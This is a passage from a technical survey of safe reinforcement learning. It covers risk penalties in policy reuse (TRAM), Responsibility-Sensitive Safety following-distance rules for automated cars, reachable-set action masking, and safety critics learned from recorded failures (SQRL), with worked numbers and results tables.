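Route A returns 10 and Route B returns 9. At c = 0.5, the scores at the fork are 8.46 for Route A and 8.20 for Route B, so the robot drives through the zone. At c = 1, they are 6.92 and 7.39, so it goes around. The choice changes where Route A's extra penalty equals its extra return, at c = 1 / (3.08 − 1.61), or about 0.68.

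That value depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance δ | Risk of Route A | Risk of Route B | Route B wins if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5.10 | 1.83 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.08 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 5.98 |

At any tolerance below 0.154, TRAM discards Route A regardless of its return. At a tolerance of 1, the barrier is almost a plain penalty on exposure, under which the preferred route changes when c is about 6.5. Designers therefore can't judge how cautious a setting is from c alone.

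Like exposure, the barrier also doesn't reflect how many runs enter the zone. Routes A and C get the same risk of 3.08, although Route C enters the zone in only 19 runs out of 100. If even one entry matters, designers can replace exposure with the hit probability, as Chehade and colleagues do in some of their later experiments.

### What the transfer bound covers

The accompanying theorem bounds how far TRAM's policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the new task, where "best" means the highest return minus c times the risk. The bound has two parts. The first depends on how much the new task's reward differs from that of the most similar source task, and it is zero if the library contains a policy for exactly the new reward. The second is 4Lc, where L is the largest change in risk per unit of change in occupancy. This part stays positive even when the rewards match exactly, because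 a safer policy than any in the library may exist.

This second part gives little information about safety. In the first version, Chehade and colleagues derived it from the fact that the total absolute difference between two occupancies can't exceed 2, so the risks of two policies can't differ by more than 2L. This limit holds for any two policies, however reckless one of them is. The second part can also be large. For the log barrier with a tolerance of 0.2, L is about 11 at Route A's exposure and grows without limit as exposure nears the tolerance. With L at 11 and c = 0.68, the term 4Lc is about 30, while the returns in the example are 9 and 10.

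The theorem concerns a weighted score, so a high enough return can compensate for a high risk. It therefore does not guarantee a hard limit on exposure or the lowest risk the library could achieve. The tolerance δ is a hard limit only for individual sources, because TRAM screens them one at a time.

The theorem also assumes that the robot moves as it did in training. A wet floor may break this assumption because wheels slip on it. The revised version adds a term for errors in the model of the robot's motion. If only the transitions are wrong, this term is 4γ²Bδₚ/(1 − γ)², where B is an upper limit on the size of the estimated source values and δₚ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured in total variation. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 per cent, the term is 3.24B, so the bound allows a loss of more than three times this limit. The actual loss may be far smaller, but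 the bound is too loose to guarantee that.

### Risks that arise from switching

TRAM measures the risk of each source as if the robot followed it from start to finish. But the robot may switch sources after a few steps, and the resulting path can be dangerous even if every source is safe on its own.

Suppose two source policies start in the same hallway. The first enters a storeroom and immediately leaves by a side door. The second stays in the hallway, but from the storeroom it would take the shortest route to the goal, which crosses a wet patch. Neither policy touches the wet patch from the normal starting point, so both have an exposure of 0. TRAM may follow the first policy into the storeroom and then switch to the second because the second has a higher expected return from there. If the robot then crosses the patch at steps 2 and 3, its exposure is 0.154. Raising c doesn't prevent this,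 because both policies receive the same penalty and it cancels out when TRAM compares them.

Chehade and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe TRAM as a surrogate that scores sources, not an exact optimiser of the combined policy's occupancy. They use the term "stitching mismatch" for the gap between how the combined policy behaves and the source behaviour behind its scores. In the storeroom example, the gap in exposure is 0.154. More generally, if the combined policy's occupancy differs from a source's by a total of m, its risk can exceed that source's by at most L × m. Designers can estimate the mismatch only by running the combined policy, and a safety certificate would also need reliable limits on the errors in those estimates. They can use the same runs to measure the combined policy's exposure and hit probability directly, which is probably the more useful check before deployment.

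Another approach optimises the risk of the combination from the outset. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* arranges trained agents in a graph, where each path is a possible sequence of agents, and searches for the path with the lowest value-at-risk. This is the loss that the whole sequence exceeds only with a chosen small probability, where loss measures violations of requirements such as safety. The algorithm builds up its estimate for a sequence step by step using the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Its handovers follow the graph, while TRAM may switch at every step.

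A fixed penalty for each source causes a further problem, because it is the same whether the danger lies ahead of the robot or behind it. Suppose a run begins on the far side of Route A's danger zone. Continuing along Route A is safe and worth, say, 11. Route B's policy would take the robot back through the zone to the other corridor, which is worth 10. At c = 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, Route A scores 11 − 3.08 = 7.92 and Route B scores 10 − 1.61 = 8.39. The robot therefore turns round and drives through the danger zone, because TRAM has given Route B the penalty of a safe route.

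In the grid experiments, the missing information is available because every cell has its own feature, so the successor features give the expected future time in the danger zone from any state and action. For Route A, this total drops to zero once the robot is past the zone. An agent that subtracted a multiple of this total from the return would then continue along Route A. However, it would lose the barrier's steep rise near the tolerance, because a successor feature gives only a sum over time, and the barrier applies a logarithm to such a sum. The proof in the first version avoids this difficulty by assuming that a policy's risk hardly changes from one state to the next, which is least plausible at the edge of a danger zone.

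### Tests against risk-neutral reuse

For the grid experiments, Chehade and colleagues trained three risk-neutral source policies, two of which cut through the danger block. They then compared TRAM, with a barrier tolerance of 0.5, against the same rule with return variance in place of the barrier, on ten new layouts. TRAM avoided the danger in almost all of them. The variance version failed on several where the position or shape of the block had changed, and in two of these it found no path to the goal. Where the block was unchanged from training, both versions found a safe path. The danger cells also carry a negative reward in this grid, so the return contained some information about them, but the variance version used it poorly.

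The next test used Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm on which Gimelfarb and colleagues had also tested their method. Four source policies had each learned to reach a different target. The new task had a fifth target and a forbidden region that did not exist during training, and a run failed if the arm's tip entered that region. Over 100 runs with c = 5, TRAM failed far less often than risk-neutral reuse, though the tip ended slightly farther from the target on average.

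TRAM achieved this without changing any network weights, though the result comes from one target and one forbidden region. Each failure rate is based on 100 runs, so its margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

### Comparison with a policy trained for the hazard

Chehade and colleagues examined how much safety TRAM loses by not retraining. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots for safety research. A small mobile robot had to reach a goal at coordinates (0.5, 0.5), and the danger zone was a circle of radius 0.18 around (0.245, 0.245), on the straight line from the origin to the goal. Each evaluation used 300 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The library contained 39 sources, none trained on the new goal. The stored risk was each source's hit probability, estimated from test runs. Exposure would have been a poor measure for episodes this long, because with a discount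 factor of 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

The values of c had to be far higher than in the arm task because the source values here range from about 100 to 100,000, while a hit probability cannot exceed 1. A penalty affects the choice only if c is in the tens of thousands or more. A weight that works for one library may therefore be meaningless for another.

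For comparison, they trained a policy directly on the new task for 750,000 steps with constrained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of a widely used learning algorithm. A separate critic estimated the risk, and the algorithm adjusted the penalty on risk to target a hit probability of 0.10.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
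| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

The PPO policy missed its safety target by a wide margin even though it trained on the exact danger zone. This result comes from one training run, but it shows that including a constraint in the training objective does not guarantee that the policy will satisfy it. TRAM at its highest weight was the only setting to get below 10 per cent, but it reached the goal in just one run out of ten.

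Chehade and colleagues' conclusion that neither method dominates the other holds at the highest weight, but at the other two weights TRAM has both more hits and fewer successes than PPO. Even at the highest weight, TRAM looks weak compared with a trivial alternative, which is to run the PPO policy in a randomly chosen 36 per cent of episodes and leave the robot parked in the rest. If a parked robot is safe, this lowers the hit probability to 0.086, the same as TRAM's, and the robot still reaches the goal in about 36 per cent of episodes.

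The same method can test whether a higher c makes TRAM more selective or merely less active. If the robot follows TRAM at c = 64,000 in 24 per cent of episodes and stays parked in the rest, it has a hit probability of 0.086 and a success rate of 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at c = 1,000,000. By this measure, raising the penalty to c = 1,000,000 was worse than keeping it at 64,000 and parking the robot in more episodes.

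The result depends on the size of the danger zone, which Chehade and colleagues varied with the same library. Each cell gives the share of 300 episodes in which the robot reached the goal, followed by the share in which it entered the zone:

| c | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.18 | Radius 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 96% / 25% | 76% / 47% | 89% / 87% |
| 64,000 | 78% / 12% | 62% / 34% | 65% / 56% |
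| 128,000 | 60% / 7% | 33% / 27% | 43% / 45% |
| 256,000 | 35% / 7% | 27% / 33% | 39% / 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 23% / 4% | 12% / 12% | 9% / 19% |

TRAM does well with the smallest zone but not with the largest. With the smallest, raising c from 32,000 to 128,000 cuts the hit probability from 25 to 7 per cent and leaves a success rate of 60 per cent, whereas parking the robot often enough to match that hit probability would leave only 28 per cent. With the largest, TRAM at c = 1,000,000 reaches the goal in 9 per cent of runs, whereas parking would have left about 20 per cent. TRAM can only recombine behaviour that its library contains, and probably some of the 39 sources happen to pass around a small obstacle, but few or none go around a large one and still reach the goal.

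The table also shows risk rising with c in places. At a radius of 0.30, the hit probability rises from 45 per cent at c = 128,000 to 55 per cent at c = 256,000. In an exact solution of the underlying problem, risk never increases with c, the weight on risk. Chehade and colleagues attribute the reversals to the limited number of episodes and to switching among sources with similar risks. The increase at radius 0.30 is about two and a half standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation and switching probably plays a part. An operator who raises the penalty should therefore check that the robot has become safer.

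### One source per episode or a new choice at every step

Switching between sources can create new risks, so designers might prefer to choose one source at the start and keep it. Chehade and colleagues compared the two approaches with a danger zone of radius 0.09. The penalty was −log(1 − p), where p is a source's probability of entering the zone, so it is small for safe sources and very large for a source that almost always enters.

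| Choice of source | c | Reached the goal | Entered the danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | 0 | 100% | 90.7% |
| Once per episode | 1.0 | 62.7% | 49.7% |
| Once per episode | 1.5 | 46.0% | 29.3% |
| Once per episode | 2.0 | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| At every step | 10,000 | 87.9% | 41.1% |
| At every step | 12,000 | 81.4% | 28.9% |
| At every step | 16,000 | 72.0% | 21.6% |

The weights differ so much because the single choice compares whole-episode returns of about 0 to 2, while the step-by-step choice compares the much larger source values. The outcomes can still be compared, and switching does much better. When both robots have a hit probability of about 29 per cent, the one that switches sources reaches the goal in 81 per cent of episodes, and the one that keeps a single source does so in 46 per cent. The switching figures are averages over three evaluation seeds, and each average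 has a 95 per cent margin of at most 8 percentage points. Each single-source figure comes from one evaluation, but sampling noise could hardly explain a difference of 35 points.

Switching can therefore make the robot safer as well as more dangerous. One source may be good at approaching the zone and another at getting past it, and the combination can be better than either alone. In runs with a low c, however, just three of the 39 sources chose almost all the actions, with shares of about 81, 14 and 5 per cent. The stitching mismatch depends on the handovers between sources, and with only three active, a designer could reasonably inspect each handover.

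### Computing costs

Once the risks are stored, TRAM with 20 sources takes 2.65 milliseconds per action on the processor that Chehade and colleagues used, which is fast enough for more than 350 decisions per second.

Estimating the risks takes longer. A 1,000-step test run of one source takes about 0.94 seconds, so testing 39 sources one after another takes about half an hour with 50 runs each, or about two hours with 200. Constrained PPO needs about 40 minutes of training for each new task. TRAM is clearly faster only if the sources run in parallel, which reduces the time for 200 runs each to about three minutes, or if the designers estimate the risks from data they already have.

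Designers can calculate exposure to a new danger zone directly from the occupancy, provided it covers the places where zones may appear. Occupancy isn't enough to calculate hit probability, because it merges all runs into one set of shares. If the designers keep complete recordings of the source policies' movements, they can check each run against the new map and calculate either measure without new simulation, as long as the robot still moves in the same way.

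In the Safety-Gymnasium timing test, Chehade and colleagues stored the occupancy as an 80 by 80 grid over two quantities, progress towards the goal and accumulated cost. The estimate after 50 runs differed from the 200-run estimate by 0.013 in total variation, so the exposure of any set of cells would differ by at most 1.3 percentage points between the two. A difference of that size matters near the tolerance, because if Route A's exposure were 1.3 points higher, its barrier risk would rise from 3.08 to about 3.4. In general, though, a cell in this grid doesn't correspond to a place on the floor, so the designers would need recorded positions or new test runs to estimate the exposure of a new circle on the map.

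## Collision rules for automated driving

Unlike a wet patch on a warehouse floor, the danger zone around a car moves with the traffic and grows with speed, so designers cannot mark it on a map in advance, but they can write it as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the best-known formula of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

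Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the hazard in RSS as a collision that the car causes, because a car cannot prevent every collision. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, it can do nothing to ensure that nobody drives into it. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turn "reasonable" into numbers, such as how hard a driver should expect the car ahead to brake. The model has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

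### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting a car from behind leads to a minimum gap between two cars driving the same way in one lane, the rear car at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at a rate a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at a rate b, the least the model requires of it.

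During the reaction time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and its speed rises to v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so the rear car needs a further (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car stops in u²/(2B). The gap has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a reaction time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s², the distance is

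d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

At 20 m/s, that is a gap of 2.8 seconds, longer than the two seconds that many learner drivers are taught to leave.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b is smaller than B. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both cars have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end. They also suggest assuming stronger braking for a robotic car than for a human driver, which could violate this condition. If the rear car could brake at 8 m/s² and the designers assumed that the front car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the formula would give a safe distance of zero, even though the rear car would gain 2 m on the front car during the reaction time.

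The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| No acceleration during the reaction time | 45.0 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Front-car braking of 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 m |

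The rear car's braking matters most here, and the designers can measure it. They can't know how hard a particular car ahead can brake, but at this speed even the most pessimistic assumption adds only 25 m to the gap. The longer gap still reduces traffic flow. If cars are 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 m and about 840 with gaps of 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking values, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

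### What the car must do inside the zone

In this example, a gap of less than 56.5 m is a danger zone, and the failure set is a collision. RSS prescribes how the rear car must behave when the gap is unsafe but the cars have not collided. During the reaction time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not start driving.

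The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the prescribed response either restores a safe gap or brings the car to a standstill, and the definition of d ensures that there is no collision in the meantime. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The car therefore never hits the one in front, as long as that car neither brakes harder than 8 m/s² nor reverses.

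Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rule to other directions. If two cars approach each other head-on, both must brake, so the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same values, each car needs 81.5 m, and the safe gap is 163 m. Sideways distance has its own formula. A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so two cars can drive side by side in separate lanes.

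A car can check these rules against its neighbours one at a time and then follow the lowest of the resulting acceleration limits. If the rule for the car ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² and the rule for a car behind in the same lane sets no limit, the car brakes. Checking each neighbour separately takes little computation even in heavy traffic, but it depends on defining the rules so that they don't conflict. If RSS required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front.

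Such contradictions can arise where routes cross or merge, and RSS needs additional priority rules there. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects more broadly that RSS expresses obligations and permissions as equations of motion, so nobody can derive the logical consequences of the rules. The paper adds a formal logic of obligation to make such derivations possible.

### Enclosing every permitted motion

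RSS reduces the behaviour of other drivers to a few limits on acceleration. Another approach computes a vehicle's reachable set, which is every place it could reach. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) compares RSS with work by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate reachable sets for other vehicles but leave out moves for which the other driver alone would be responsible.

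The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly with time. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can speed up or brake at no more than 8 m/s². After 0.4 seconds it must be between 3.36 and 4.64 m further on, a range of 1.28 m. After two seconds the range is almost 30 m, because the car may have stopped after 6.25 m or reached 36 m if there is no speed limit. An automated car that stays out of this range is safe as long as the other driver stays within these limits, but it may have to wait a long time for a free path.

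*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, combines these sets with a learned policy for city driving. The policy chooses among 63 manoeuvres, each combining one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven levels of acceleration. Before each choice, a program plans a path for every manoeuvre that makes sense in the situation and adds an emergency ending to each path, in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes.

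The program then applies two checks. On the lane, the whole path must keep a safe distance from the predicted positions of other vehicles. At a junction, the path must stay out of any area that another vehicle could have reached by the time the car gets there. An action mask removes every manoeuvre that fails, so the policy can choose only from the rest. If none is left, the car carries out the emergency ending of its previous manoeuvre, which the program has already verified. The policy also receives a penalty of 50 for a collision and 10 whenever the mask leaves it no ordinary manoeuvre.

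Krasowski and her co-authors trained and tested the system on recorded traffic from three junctions in the German city of Aachen. In each scenario they removed one recorded car and let the agent drive in its place. The baseline agent kept the collision penalty but had no safety checks. Each cell gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, followed by the share in which it caused a collision:

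| Checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.0% | 28.8% / 0.0% |

The two checks together prevented collisions, which the penalty alone did not. Mixing baseline driving with staying parked, the comparison that made the reuse method look poor in Safety-Gymnasium, could not match this because any share of baseline driving brings some collisions. But the full checks cut the share of goals reached by 43 to 62 per cent. The lane check looks like a better trade-off at the first two junctions, where it reduced collisions and helped the car reach its goal more often, but it did neither at Heckstraße.

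The zero collision counts exclude crashes for which the other driver was to blame, such as a car running into the agent from behind. The test sets held about 1,450 scenarios, so with no collisions observed, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2 per cent. Any stronger safety claim depends on the proof. The researchers also left out pedestrians and cyclists, gave the agent exact positions and speeds, and dropped a fourth, more complex junction where the agent with the checks mostly just stopped.

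Krasowski attributes the low success rate mainly to the junction check, which does not account for right of way. The agent has to wait until no other vehicle could reach the crossing, even one legally required to yield. RSS includes a right-of-way rule, so a car with priority does not have to treat every vehicle on the side road as a threat. Adding such a rule to the reachable sets would shrink them and let the agent make more progress, but it would weaken the guarantee, which would then depend on other drivers respecting priority.

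Performance also depends on what happens after a check rejects an action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note that most filters step in only at the last moment and then use a random safe action or a fixed fallback, so the agent may oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe region. Their filter checks the policy's next N steps. If it cannot verify that all of them are safe, the program simulates driving with the filter switched on, updates a temporary copy of the action values and uses that copy to choose an action. In grid worlds, even a short lookahead was often enough to find the best safe route. The method requires a finite set of states, and the argument that it finds the best route assumes that nothing else moves, so it is not yet suited to city traffic.

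### Collision risk as an input or a penalty

Designers can give the policy an estimate of the collision risk and let it learn how to respond, instead of overriding it with a mask or a replacement manoeuvre. *Risk-aware controller for autonomous vehicles using model-based collision prediction and reinforcement learning* (2023) does this with a predictor that combines vehicle dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. For example, if such a method predicts a gap of 5 m two seconds from now, with a standard deviation of 2.5 m, the chance that the gap will have closed by then is about 2 per cent.

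The agent observes the predictor's output as its state, so the predictions influence every decision but don't rule out any action. In simulation, this approach reduced collision rates by 15 per cent on average and made the cars more robust when others braked sharply. The agent was also safer and faster than the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead. If the reduction is relative to the original rate, 85 of every 100 collisions remained. That is a much weaker result than zero collisions, but the agent doesn't have to wait until every conceivable danger has passed.

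Candela Garza tried a penalty as well in his thesis, *Risk-aware and robust decision making for autonomous vehicles with reinforcement learning*, which also presents this predictor. Several automated cars, with a risk index in their reward, learned together to make way for an emergency vehicle. The emergency vehicle travelled up to 34 per cent faster, and collisions fell by 45 per cent. He later ran policies trained in simulation on a fleet of miniature cars.

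The more recent *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) builds RSS into the reward. It surrounds the car with an elliptical risk area, extends the RSS distances to more kinds of encounter and subtracts the resulting risk from the reward. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, collision rates were 21 per cent lower on average than with other reward functions, though the cars still crashed. They also made more progress along their routes, whereas Krasowski's agent became safer by giving up progress.

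RSS treats every collision the car causes as equally unacceptable. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, instead train their agent with a cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, partly to protect pedestrians and cyclists. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so the training procedure replays them more often. Unlike a pure distance rule, this cost requires someone to decide how much worse it is to hit a cyclist than to damage a bumper.

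### Checking a trajectory before the car follows it

A car can learn from a risk penalty and also have each decision checked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several such checks. In one system, a planner looks for a safe acceleration that would follow from the proposed action. If it finds none, it masks the action and feeds the rejection back into training. Another system tests the policy against formal traffic rules and switches to an emergency response when the policy fails. A third hands control to a rule-based driver when the policy's uncertainty is too high.

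Mobileye intended RSS as a check on an automated car's decisions. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes it as a "safety seal" on those decisions and adapts it to assist human drivers by braking early. The check uses only the planner's output and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Mobileye calls the model open, verifiable and crucial to deploying automated cars at scale. It also explains that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a sudden obstacle if this does not cause another collision. These are the developer's descriptions of its own design, and they don't establish how often the check rejects a trajectory on real roads or misses a dangerous one.

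### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof holds only if its assumptions do, but the rule has some slack, so one broken assumption need not end in a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 56.5 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car responds as slowly and gently as the rules permit, it hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s. If it holds its speed during the reaction time instead of accelerating, it stops 6.5 m short.

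Several assumptions can also fail at once. If a slippery road halves the braking of both cars, the safe distance rises to 92 m, and a car that still keeps 56.5 m may hit the other at about 12 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow, but the car has to recognise the road conditions.

Sensor errors raise the same problem. If the sensors can overestimate the gap by 1 m, the designers can add 1 m to the required distance. If they can overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the automated car needs another 2.4 m. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes such an error limit in its proof and replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. In a simulated cruise-control task, ordinary training led to 13,983 unsafe actions. With this replacement there were none, and the total reward rose from 529 to 967. However,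 the guarantee holds only if the camera system locates every relevant object to within the stated limit, and no extra margin helps if it misses a car altogether.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose guarding against detection failures with at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. If each fails in one hour out of 30,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, but fog or heavy rain can disturb several sensors at once.

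Defenders of formal rules can reply that these assumptions are at least explicit, so engineers can test them. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and derives monitors from the proof. The monitors report any mismatch between the simulated cars and the model. Researchers can use these reports to correct the model. Engineers could also search traffic recordings for drivers who brake harder than 8 m/s².

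The alternative is to drive until the statistics are convincing, which is impractical for very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that automated cars should be a thousand times safer. Testing on the road whether a car meets that standard would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even a much weaker test can mislead, because a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million test hours without any.

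The reply is convincing up to a point, but engineers still have to test the assumptions that can be tested. Some designs make this harder. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (2026) describes a shift from separate modules for perception and planning towards single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Such a network may never produce the list of positions and speeds that RSS needs, in which case the designers have to add a separate perception system for the RSS check and verify that system too.

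A proof also doesn't give the probability that its assumptions will fail. If the car can cause a crash only when at least one assumption is false, the probability of such a crash is at most the probability of a false assumption. If an assumption is false in one hour out of 10,000, this bound is 100,000 times higher than the target of one fatal accident per billion hours, although most hours with a false assumption would pass without a crash. To turn the bound into a realistic estimate, engineers need to know how often a false assumption leads to harm, which requires failure probabilities learned from accidents.

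## Learning the probability of failure from recorded accidents

Most hazards have no formula as simple as the one for safe following distance. It is easy to see that a walking robot has fallen or that a robot hand has dropped a cube, but much harder to list the joint angles and speeds that lead to the failure. A safety critic learns these warning signs from recorded failures. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), and later work still uses its safety critic as a starting point.

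SQRL needs a label I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the run. It also needs a way to collect examples of failure without doing unacceptable damage, such as a simulator, a slow-moving robot under supervision or an archive of car accidents.

### Tracing a fall back to its causes

A recorded fall shows when the robot failed, but not which earlier action was dangerous. The critic works this out with a recursive equation:

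Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. A failure state scores 1. In any other state, an action scores γ times the average score one step later. Training repeatedly moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an action that always leads to a fall on the next step scores 0.9, and one that always leads to a fall two steps later scores 0.81. An action that leads half the time to a situation scored 0.81, and otherwise to safety, scores 0.9 × ½ × 0.81 ≈ 0.36. Over many updates, a fall raises the scores of the earlier actions that led to it. With γ = 1, an action's score would be the probability of eventually falling after taking it.

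The program uses the critic as a filter. It samples several actions from the policy, discards those the critic scores above a threshold ε, and picks among the rest according to their probabilities under the policy. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest score.

### Certain failures with low scores

Discounting makes this score underestimate the true risk, the same problem Geibel and Wysotzki warned about. With γ = 0.9, a failure certain to happen in 20 steps scores 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 lets it through.

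Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. At 26 m it can still avoid the wall. If it holds its speed for one more step, it has 24 m left and will hit the wall 20 steps later, even with the brakes fully on. The critic gives that step a score of 0.9²¹ = 0.11, so the filter accepts the action that makes the crash unavoidable.

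Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. At those settings, the method allows an action if a fall is certain in seven steps (a score of 0.08) but rejects it if the fall is certain in six (0.12). This does no harm if the robot can still save itself six steps before it would fall, but a heavy or fast machine may need more warning.

A value of γ close to 1 has a different drawback, because small risks accumulate over a long run. With γ = 1, nearly every action of an accident-prone policy would score close to 1, and the filter could not separate good actions from bad. With γ = 0.7, a background risk of 1 per cent per step adds only about 0.02 to the score, so immediate dangers stand out.

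Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid the recursion by training a classifier. Every step of a failed run can serve as a positive example, but there are no certain negatives, because an action that ended well once may end badly the next time. They therefore train the classifier F to distinguish steps in failed runs from steps drawn from all runs, and convert its output with Bayes' theorem:

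P(failure | s, a) = F / (1 − F)

For example, suppose one run in ten fails, and a manoeuvre accounts for 4 per cent of the steps in failed runs and 1 per cent of steps overall. Then F = 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.01) = 0.29, and the probability of failure is 0.4. The estimate doesn't decrease with distance from the accident. Zhang and Guo use it to penalise the reward and to stop training runs before they fail. They report that their method performed about as well in four simulated robot tasks as a leading method that learns a model of the environment.

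### The estimate depends on what the agent does next

Walking up to a ledge is harmless if the robot then stops. Suppose the policy steps off 30 per cent of the time once it reaches the ledge. With γ = 0.9, the approach scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. But if the filter would block the step off the ledge anyway, the approach scores 0 and should pass. The right score therefore depends on which actions the filter blocks, which in turn depends on the scores.

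Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem when choosing data for the critic. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, so falls follow even careful actions. A critic trained on all of this experience becomes too pessimistic. They therefore define the score for the filtered policy and train the critic mainly on that policy's recent runs.

Their code departs from this definition by drawing the next action on the right-hand side of the equation from the unfiltered policy. A new critic predicts that most actions will fail, and it would reject many safe actions if its own filter were also used to choose the next action. With the unfiltered policy, the score overestimates the risk of failure, because it includes mistakes that the filter would prevent.

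SQRL trains the policy and the critic together on an easier task and then moves both to a new one. During pre-training, the agent prefers actions that score just below the threshold, which gives the critic data about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. On the new task, the filter checks every action, and a penalty with an adjustable weight pushes the policy towards actions that pass. The designers have to tune ε and γ during pre-training, since tuning them on the new task could cause accidents.

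### What SQRL achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three kinds of simulated task. In the first, a point had to cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits, despite random noise in its movements, or take a longer route around them. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s had to reach 0.4 m/s without falling, or cope with 25 per cent more friction under its feet. In the third, a five-fingered hand that had learned to give a cube a quarter turn had to rotate it a further eighth of a turn without dropping it.

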